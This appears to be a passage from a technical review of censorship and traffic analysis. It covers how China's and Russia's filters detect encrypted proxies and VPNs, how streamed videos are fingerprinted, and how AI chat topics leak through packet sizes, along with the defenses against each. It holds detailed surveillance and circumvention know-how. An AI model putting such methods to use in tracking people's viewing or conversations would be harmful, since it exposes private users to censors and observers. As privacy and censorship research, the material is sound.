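Shadowsocks and VMess, two proxy protocols popular in China, and obfs4, a pluggable transport for Tor, encrypt everything from the first byte, leaving no fixed pattern for a signature to match. But most ordinary encrypted connections begin with a readable handshake, so a connection that looks random from the start is unusual.

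A tunnel that imitates a Skype call has to reproduce Skype's normal packets and its responses to errors, lost data and unexpected messages, because a censor needs only one difference to detect it. Amir Houmansadr and colleagues called imitation "fundamentally flawed" and recommended sending the traffic through the real protocol instead.

Tunneling through a valuable service follows this advice. Tools have hidden traffic in cloud storage, email and internet calls, where blocking the whole service would hurt businesses and anger the public. Snowflake, another transport for Tor, uses WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in browsers. Censors can still detect a tool that uses a genuine protocol in an unusual way, and they have recognized Snowflake by details of its handshake. The method also fails if a government decides it can do without the service.

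### China's rules against random-looking traffic

From 2019 the Great Firewall identified Shadowsocks servers by picking out suspicious connections based on the length and randomness of their first packet, then probing the servers. Shadowsocks and similar tools became resistant to probing, and from September 2020 they worked in China again. On November 6, 2021, users reported that their servers had stopped working. The firewall was now blocking connections within moments and, in more than 99 percent of researchers' tests, without sending a probe first.

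Wu and colleagues worked out the new rules by sending specially prepared data from rented servers in China to their own servers in the United States and recording what got through. The firewall exempted connections that looked ordinary and blocked the rest, rather than trying to recognize Shadowsocks or any other tool. It let a connection through if the first packet began like common web traffic, contained enough readable text, or had a clear imbalance between ones and zeros, which encrypted data rarely has. These rules are far simpler than any neural network, and they disabled several widely used tools at once.

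The rules also matched some harmless traffic. The researchers applied them, without blocking anything, to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder, where they expected few people to be evading censorship. The rules would have blocked about 0.6 percent of the connections. Many of those can't have been random-looking proxies, because they shared the same opening bytes. One sequence of six bytes began 5 percent of them, which would practically never happen with random data.

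The Great Firewall reduced the damage by applying the rules narrowly. Of 5.5 million addresses that the researchers tested, 98 percent were unaffected. The affected ones belonged mainly to companies that rent servers to individuals, where people often set up proxies. Even there, the firewall blocked a matching connection only about 26 percent of the time. After a block, it also stopped the user from reaching the same port on that server for up to three minutes. A user who makes ten connections therefore has about a 95 percent chance of triggering at least one block,

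1 − (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.95,

while someone whose harmless program makes a single matching connection will probably notice nothing.

The rules were also easy to defeat once researchers understood them. Developers began changing their tools in January 2022, and the changes still worked in February 2023. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Wu dates the end of this blocking to March 15, 2023. The talk's timeline places the start of the blocking two days before a major Communist Party meeting and the end two days after the annual session of China's parliament. The timing suggests that political events influenced how much blocking the authorities wanted, but does not prove it.

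### A handshake inside the tunnel

Xue, Kallitsis and colleagues (2024), in *Fingerprinting Obfuscated Proxy Traffic with Encapsulated TLS Handshakes*, looked for a weakness that different obfuscation methods share. When someone opens an HTTPS site through a proxy, the browser still carries out a TLS handshake with the site, inside the proxy's encrypted connection. The browser typically sends a few hundred bytes, the site answers with several thousand, including its certificate, and the browser replies again. The proxy's encryption hides the content of these messages but not their approximate sizes or order. A direct connection to a website rarely contains a second handshake inside an encrypted stream, so finding one suggests a proxy.

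The detection method measures how closely a connection's opening packets resemble a typical handshake. It uses fairly simple statistics and learns from ordinary TLS traffic, which censors already have plenty of. The researchers tested it at Merit for 30 days starting in March 2023, on 23 proxy configurations and more than 110 million customer connections.

| Type of proxy connection | Share detected |
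|---|---|
| Shadowsocks, VMess, VLESS and Trojan in standard form | 74–85% |
| Proxies inside one or more further protocols | 69–88% |
| XTLS-Vision, with heavy padding | 51% |
| obfs4, with heavy padding | 44% |
| Several streams combined in one connection | 13–37% |

Adding another layer of encryption made little difference because the inner handshake kept its shape. Combining streams (*multiplexing*) was more effective because it put packets from other streams between those of the handshake, so it helps much less when only one stream is active.

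The method wrongly flagged 0.0544 percent of customers' ordinary TLS connections, or about one in 1,800. The two heavily padded protocols, XTLS-Vision and obfs4, required adapted classifiers that produced more false alarms. The XTLS-Vision classifier wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of TLS connections, and the obfs4 classifier wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of the connections whose protocol the system could not identify.

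Xue and colleagues point out that a censor can tolerate many missed connections, because one detection is enough to block a proxy server. Browsing through a proxy can produce hundreds of connections. A classifier that had a 15 percent chance of detecting each one, independently of the others, would have a 96 percent chance of detecting at least one of twenty connections. But blocking a server after one detection also makes false alarms more harmful. The 63,887 connections that the main classifier flagged at Merit went to 7,100 servers, many of which provided streaming, games or content delivery. A provider that blocked every server after one detection could have cut its customers off from thousands of legitimate servers within a month.

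The method's accuracy also depends on the version of TLS that websites use. It worked best on TLS 1.2, whose longer handshake is more distinctive. When the researchers visited 1,000 popular sites, 38 percent of the connections used TLS 1.2 and the rest used TLS 1.3. A classifier trained on TLS 1.3 detected more proxies but raised considerably more false alarms. As websites abandon TLS 1.2, a censor will have to accept either fewer detections or more false alarms.

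Padding and multiplexing also have limits that better tuning can't remove, because padding can't shrink packets and multiplexing can't reduce the number of exchanges between the two ends. A TLS tunnel that carries a second handshake starts with more data and more exchanges than a direct visit. In the researchers' data, two simple rules about this opening stage excluded 82.5 percent of legitimate connections and only 1.5 percent of proxied ones. The remaining 17.5 percent of legitimate connections would still be far too many to block, but a slower, more careful classifier would have much less traffic to examine.

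Proxies also share a weakness in timing. A proxy acknowledges the user's packets itself, but the website's replies have to come from farther away. The replies therefore take longer than the acknowledgements, and changing packet contents or sizes does not shorten the extra distance. *The Discriminative Power of Cross Layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic* (2025) tested this difference on controlled networks and on traffic from an internet provider, and concluded that it could expose several proxy protocols at once.

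### What a small error rate means for a country

Suppose a country has 100 million internet users, and each makes 100 legitimate connections a day that are long enough to classify. With the error rate of the handshake test, a national filter would block

100,000,000 × 100 × 0.000544 ≈ 5.4 million

legitimate connections a day. At 0.6 percent, the rate for China's rules without their restrictions, it would block 60 million. At the 0.0039 percent of the OpenVPN test, it would block 390,000.

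Proxies account for so few connections that even the 5.4 million would probably outnumber the proxy connections the filter caught. Xue and colleagues expect this and caution against calling any of the tested proxies "broken" based on their results. They add that a government has to consider public opinion and the cost of running the system.

Some governments accept such errors anyway. They can restrict the filter to data centers where people could host proxies, as China did, and may tolerate more errors at politically sensitive times. The errors also harm others more than the governments themselves. A company whose cloud service fails may not know that a filter caused the problem, and may have no one to complain to.

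The evidence about which error rate China's engineers consider acceptable is weak. Lantern reports that a Chinese research group, MESA Lab, estimated in its internal reading notes on the handshake study that the Great Firewall could tolerate a false positive rate below 0.6 percent. But the Chinese sentence Lantern quotes says only that the study recommends looking at results below that rate. The study took the 0.6 percent figure from measurements by Wu's group, so the notes may just repeat an outside estimate.

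### Russia's plans for AI-based filtering

Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, filters traffic with devices it has installed in internet providers' networks. These devices already block connections by IP address, site name and protocol signature. In 2026, Russian media reported two separate plans to add machine learning.

Kommersant's *Пропускная дееспособность* (October 2026) described a draft national plan for AI up to 2030. The draft proposed using AI to make VPN blocking 95 percent effective and to analyze the features of 70 percent of the VPN services that Russia blocks. The digital development ministry replied that the current draft contains no such measure. A person familiar with the discussions told the newspaper that ministries propose many measures for such plans and that some never go ahead.

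The 95 percent figure was therefore a goal in an earlier draft, and nobody has reported a test that achieved it. It is also unclear whether the figure referred to VPN services, servers or connections. The headline of TechRadar's *Russia's next tool to fight VPNs appears to be AI* nevertheless says the numbers suggest the tool is "scarily effective".

Amir (2026) notes in *Russia drafted plans for AI that could block 95% of VPNs* that the machine learning filter is a separate project with its own budget. In January, Forbes Russia reported that Roskomnadzor planned to spend 2.27 billion rubles on it, about $27 million at October's exchange rate. On November 13, Forbes reported that Roskomnadzor had built the system. Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026) traces this to the regulator's program document. According to that document, a Russian-made model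 runs on in-house equipment.

Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть решила, что вы используете VPN. И попробуйте теперь доказать обратное*, adds that the system is connected to the existing filtering devices and does not use a large language model. Roskomnadzor has not disclosed who developed the model or how it works, and has not published any test results, accuracy figures or false-positive rates. The evidence so far supports the claim that a filter exists, but not that it blocks VPNs better than the older methods.

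Russian experts disagree about what the filter probably does. In The Moscow Times' *Роскомнадзор потратил 2 миллиарда рублей на ИИ для блокировок VPN* (2026), Dmitry Kuteynikov of RKS Global expects it to use outward signs to estimate how likely a connection is to be a VPN, and to cause problems even for services that change addresses and disguise their traffic. Leonid Konik of Comnews Research says the regulator currently uses a neural network only to analyze signatures and would need to add behavioral analysis. Antipov describes a design that would fit Konik's account, in which the model finds new signatures in the background and the existing devices apply them. This would need much less computing power than running a neural network on every connection, and could still help the regulator block a VPN protocol sooner after it changes.

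Businesses worry mainly about errors. Company VPNs and connections to cloud services can resemble the VPNs that Roskomnadzor wants to block, and Kuteynikov expects the filter to block some of them by mistake. A network industry source quoted by Kommersant put the current share of errors at 5 to 6 percent. He probably meant a share of blocking decisions, because a filter that stopped 5 percent of all legitimate connections would make ordinary browsing unreliable. He suggested using AI only to flag suspicious servers, then connecting to each one to confirm that it is a VPN before blocking it. This is essentially the two-stage method that worked at Merit, but there is no public evidence that Roskomnadzor's new filter includes such a check.

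Russia is spending most of the money on equipment. Roskomnadzor planned to spend almost 10.2 billion rubles on installing and upgrading its filtering devices in 2026, more than four times the cost of the machine learning project. Monakhova reports in *Расходы на фильтрацию интернет-трафика в России удвоят* that nearly 60 billion rubles of spending on the filtering system is planned from 2027 to 2029. The ministry also wants to increase the devices' capacity 2.5 times to 954 terabits per second by 2030. With more capacity, Russia could apply address lists and signatures to more of its traffic even if the new model works poorly.

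## Inferring videos and AI chat topics from encrypted streams

An observer who recognizes a connection to a video service or an AI chatbot may also be able to tell which film is playing or what the user is asking about. Both services send content in pieces as the user watches or reads, and the size of each piece depends on the content.

### Why video streams leak

A streaming service cuts each video into segments, typically 2 to 15 seconds long, and stores every segment at several quality levels. The player first downloads a manifest, a file that lists the segments. It then fetches segments one after another to build up a buffer, and after that fetches a new one each time it finishes playing one. An observer sees a long burst of data at the start and then separate bursts at regular intervals.

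The bursts vary in size because video encoders use more data for complicated scenes. Two seconds of a car chase might take 1,200 kilobytes, and two seconds of a quiet conversation 500. Encryption barely changes these sizes, so each film produces its own sequence of bursts, such as 500, 1,200, 900 and 600 kilobytes, and few other films match it for long.

*Beauty and the Burst* (2017), by Roei Schuster and colleagues, was an early demonstration of this with neural networks. Their network learned to recognize Netflix, YouTube, Amazon and Vimeo videos by the amount of traffic in each quarter of a second. Like other attacks based on machine learning, it needed recordings of each video's traffic under realistic conditions. It covered fewer than 1,000 videos.

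Björklund and Duvignau (2025), in *Endangered Privacy*, collected segment sizes without playing the videos, since any player can obtain these sizes from the service. They automated this for 242,000 videos, the complete catalogs of Amazon Prime Video, Max and the Swedish broadcaster SVT. Their system matches the observed bursts to the closest video in this collection, without training a classifier. It was more than 99.5 percent accurate, needed 60 to 90 seconds of traffic and could start at any point in the video.

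A complete catalog also reduces the base rate problem, because nearly everything a customer can watch is on the attacker's list. An attacker can't compile a complete catalog of YouTube, which has an estimated 10 billion videos. Walsh, Barton and Kölsch (2025), in *Improved Open-World Fingerprinting Increases Threat to Streaming Video Privacy*, tested attacks in which most videos were unknown to the classifier. The table, taken from Lantern's summary, shows the largest catalog on which the best attack could find half of the monitored viewings at a given precision.

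| Connection | 50% precision | 10% precision |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 37.5 million videos | 337.5 million videos |
| Tor | 4.8 million videos | 42.9 million videos |

The figures fit Wang's r-precision formula if the attacker monitors 60 videos and people are equally likely to watch any video on the platform. A popular video would therefore be easier to monitor than the table suggests, and an obscure one harder. According to Lantern, Tor raised the false-positive rate about eightfold, even assuming the attacker had already recognized the visit to the video platform.

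An ordinary VPN helps much less. Björklund and Duvignau report that their attack remains effective through one, and Henriksson and Liman found the same when they tested a similar attack through Mullvad with DAITA off.

### Dodge: changing what the player requests

Most defenses against video fingerprinting need changes to the server. *Dodge* (Witwer, Hasselquist and colleagues, 2026) modifies only dash.js, a widely used video player. The modified player can control the size of each burst by requesting part of a segment or data that it will discard.

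Their test defense puts videos into groups and makes every video in a group produce the same sequence of requests. Suppose the first segments of three videos are 500, 1,000 and 1,200 kilobytes. The player can request 500 kilobytes and then 700 for each video. It discards the second delivery for the smallest segment, overlaps the two requests by 200 kilobytes for the middle one, and uses both deliveries in full for the largest. The three downloads total 3,600 kilobytes instead of 2,700, an overhead of 33 percent.

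The player also keeps requesting data after a shorter video ends, so all the videos in a group appear equally long. It waits a random time between requests because the time it takes to process real and discarded data could otherwise reveal the video.

As with Tamaraw, an attacker can at best identify the group and guess which of its videos is playing, so if each group has k equally likely videos, accuracy cannot exceed 1/k.

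Witwer and colleagues grouped 1,400 YouTube videos, each 5 to 7 minutes long, and calculated the extra data needed at the highest quality.

| Videos per group | Highest possible accuracy | Bandwidth overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 21% |
| 5 | 20% | 49% |
| 10 | 10% | 73% |
| 20 | 5% | 107% |

They then played videos from groups of ten and trained a video version of Robust Fingerprinting on the protected traffic. With picture and sound, its accuracy within a group was between 9.4 and 14.2 percent, close to the 10 percent limit. Accuracy slightly above the limit comes from the timing of packets within each delivery, which the server controls and the player cannot change.

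Viewers would notice little on a fast connection. About 68 percent of the sessions played without interruption, and the rest stalled for an average of 1.6 seconds, mainly near the start. But each session had 100 megabits per second available and the server was next to the player, so the 73 percent extra data might cause more trouble on a slow mobile connection.

The 1/k limit also does not account for other evidence. Published view counts may show that one video in a group is far more popular than the rest, and viewers may pause or skip at characteristic moments. Someone also has to prepare the request sequences in advance for every video. The random defenses that Pulls and colleagues designed for VPNs need no such preparation and showed early promise against video fingerprinting, but nobody has measured their effect on viewing.

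### Why AI chat leaks

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Most services send tokens as the model produces them so the user can start reading immediately. If each token is sent in its own message, an observer can subtract the fixed number of extra bytes from the message's size to get the token's length. For the answer "I have an itchy rash", the token lengths are 1, 5, 3, 6 and 5, counting each space as part of the word after it.

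Many sentences have the same sequence of token lengths. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, note that there are almost 800,000 ways to complete "She has a … and a …" with a four-letter and a five-letter noun. They trained a language model to turn the lengths into likely text, using the previous sentence and the assistant's predictable style. It reconstructed 29 percent of the answers and inferred the topic of 55 percent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites slightly lower figures for the same attack, 27 and 53 percent. Of the 16 services that Weiss and colleagues examined, 11 were vulnerable and three more may have been.

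### Whisper Leak

Many services now put several tokens into one message, which hides the length of each token. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether the overall pattern of message sizes and the gaps between messages still reveals the topic. The 28 models they tested came from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, and are now several generations old.

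The researchers' target topic was whether money laundering is legal. They wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model and sent each one 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained three types of classifier and tested them on 20 versions that the classifiers had not seen.

The score in the next table summarizes precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent, and guessing scores about 50 percent. The last two columns give the precision that McDonald and Bar Or projected for an observer who sees 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic.

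| Model | Tokens per message | Best score | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1 | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6 | 91.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

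Seventeen of the 28 models had a best score of 97 percent or higher, and the projected precision for those 17 was 100 percent at 20 percent recall. Packet sizes alone were enough for most of them.

However, the test was too small to measure precision at such a low base rate. The paper's lower figures fit a test set with only about 2,340 unrelated questions. One false alarm among them would mean about 4.3 per 10,000 conversations, and at 20 percent recall the projected precision would be

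0.2 / (0.2 + 4.3) ≈ 4 percent.

A projection of 100 percent therefore means only that the classifier made no mistakes on a few thousand questions. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise interpreting it cautiously.

The topic was also very narrow. Most of the 100 versions ask nearly the same thing, so the answers probably resemble one another, and few random questions from Quora would be similar. The experiment does not show whether a classifier could tell a question about money laundering from one about tax fraud. However, each test covered only one question and its answer. An observer who follows a long conversation, or several by the same person, would have more evidence.

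### A benchmark of language-model traffic

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, compared three kinds of inference under common conditions. They ran ten open-weight models on their own server and sent each model the same 60 prompts 100 times. They also recorded traffic from teams of AI agents working on tasks such as fixing software or analyzing contracts. They then used a random forest to classify the traffic in a closed world.

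| What the observer infers | Choices | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that answered | 10 | 95.7% | 10% |
| The type of prompt, from the answer alone | 6 | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| The task of a team of agents | 10 | 85–86% | 10% |

The paper's abstract gives higher figures of 97.7, 76.7 and 90.7 percent, which do not match these main results.

Measurements of bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in the same direction, were the most useful for identifying the model. They gave 94.2 percent accuracy on their own, while total volume and direction gave 30.2 percent. For identifying the type of prompt, timing measurements alone were the most accurate at 55.4 percent, followed by packet size at 49.1 percent. The classifier most often confused programming prompts with mathematics prompts, since both produce long answers in several steps.

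Pouryousef and colleagues also measured the risk in bits of information. An observer trying to identify one of ten equally likely models starts with log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of uncertainty. Burst sizes in the answers removed 3.02 of those bits, while timing between packets removed 1.68.

This measure probably overstates the danger. The 3.02 bits concern only which model answered, which is rarely a secret, and the paper gives no such figure for the prompt. The smallest burst in each model's answers also tended to have a fixed size, and the ten models had eight different sizes among them. This suggests that the server sent a standard record that differed between models, perhaps because it contained the model's name. A commercial service might not send such a record, so part of the accuracy may come from a shortcut like those in traffic classification.

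The results for agents are more worrying because the task can be confidential. An observer who saw only one agent's traffic identified the team's task 66.5 or 78 percent of the time, depending on how the team was organized. An observer who saw all the agents' traffic was 83 percent accurate, but this fell to 52 percent when the classifier was tested on teams organized differently from those it was trained on.

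### What providers changed

Cloudflare began adding random padding to its AI services in 2024, in response to work by Weiss and colleagues. After McDonald and Bar Or warned providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other companies declined or never answered. Microsoft's blog post about the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), explains that OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random text to each streamed message, and that Mistral does something similar.

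McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures on versions of GPT-4o mini.

| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | None given |
| Five tokens per message | 98.2% | 94.8% | None given |
| Dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |

Sending five tokens at a time worked much better for most of the other models tested, but it delays the text slightly. In the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, packets typically arrived 19 to 52 milliseconds apart, so at one token per packet, the first of five tokens would wait roughly 80 to 200 milliseconds. Padding adds data but hardly any delay. Dummy packets don't delay the text either, and even tripling a chat's traffic adds little data compared with what a video uses.

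Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk on its padded service, despite a score of 92.9 percent. Unprotected models with similar scores, between 90 and 94 percent, had a projected precision of at most 2.3 percent at 10 percent recall. This is weak evidence for Microsoft's view, because 2.3 percent corresponds to a single false alarm in the small test set.

In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied AI companies' defenses from the outside. They found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic pad and group the text in their own chatbots, so an observer sees only packets of several thousand bytes. They considered this full protection and did not attack it. Other services still leaked information. The table shows how often a classifier identified the correct topic out of ten, for medical and for legal questions.

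| Service | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot, without a defense | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's programming interface, 1 to 3 tokens per packet | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o's programming interface, about 2 tokens per packet | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| A chatbot built on GPT with common web software | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| A simulated chatbot that receives padded text | 91.6% | 89.6% |

The last two rows show how an application can undo its supplier's protection. A company that builds a medical chatbot on GPT receives the text from OpenAI on its own server, removes any padding and forwards the text to the patient one token at a time. Anyone on the patient's Wi-Fi can then see the length of each token again. To prevent this, the company would have to add its own padding, which popular web software does not support.

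By their own measure, Zhang and colleagues also recovered about 70 percent of the information in each conversation. Their prompts followed fixed forms, such as a list of symptoms and possible diseases, so free-form conversation should be harder to recover. But *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), from the same month, describes existing defenses as largely effective against methods that reconstruct dialogue.

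Accounts also conflict on whether OpenAI pads its API responses. Zhang and colleagues write that only Cloudflare explicitly claims to pad its API, but Microsoft says OpenAI adds random text to its streamed responses. Zhang's team may have recorded its traffic before OpenAI made the change. There appears to be no published independent test of the padding that OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced in 2025.

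### Chatting through a VPN or Tor

Microsoft advises worried users to turn on a VPN, but does not report testing whether this helps. Neither McDonald and Bar Or nor Pouryousef and colleagues sent their traffic through a VPN or Tor. Apparently nobody has published a test of whether chat topics can be inferred from traffic sent that way.

An ordinary VPN adds about the same number of bytes to every packet and keeps the time between packets the same, so the pattern of packet sizes and timing would probably survive while the chatbot is the only program using the connection. Simultaneous downloads or calls would obscure it. A VPN that pads all packets to one size, as Mullvad's does with DAITA, should hide the token lengths.

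Tor's fixed-size cells should also hide token lengths. In DeepSeek's API, a message carrying one token includes about 264 bytes of standard data, so it would fit into a single 512-byte cell whether the word is short or long. An observer could still see the timing, though Tor's own delays would blur it. When McDonald and Bar Or gave their classifiers only the timing, the best score for each model was between 58 and 85 percent, compared with 71 to 100 percent when sizes were available. Those scores come from direct connections, so they are only a rough guide to what a Tor guard could learn.
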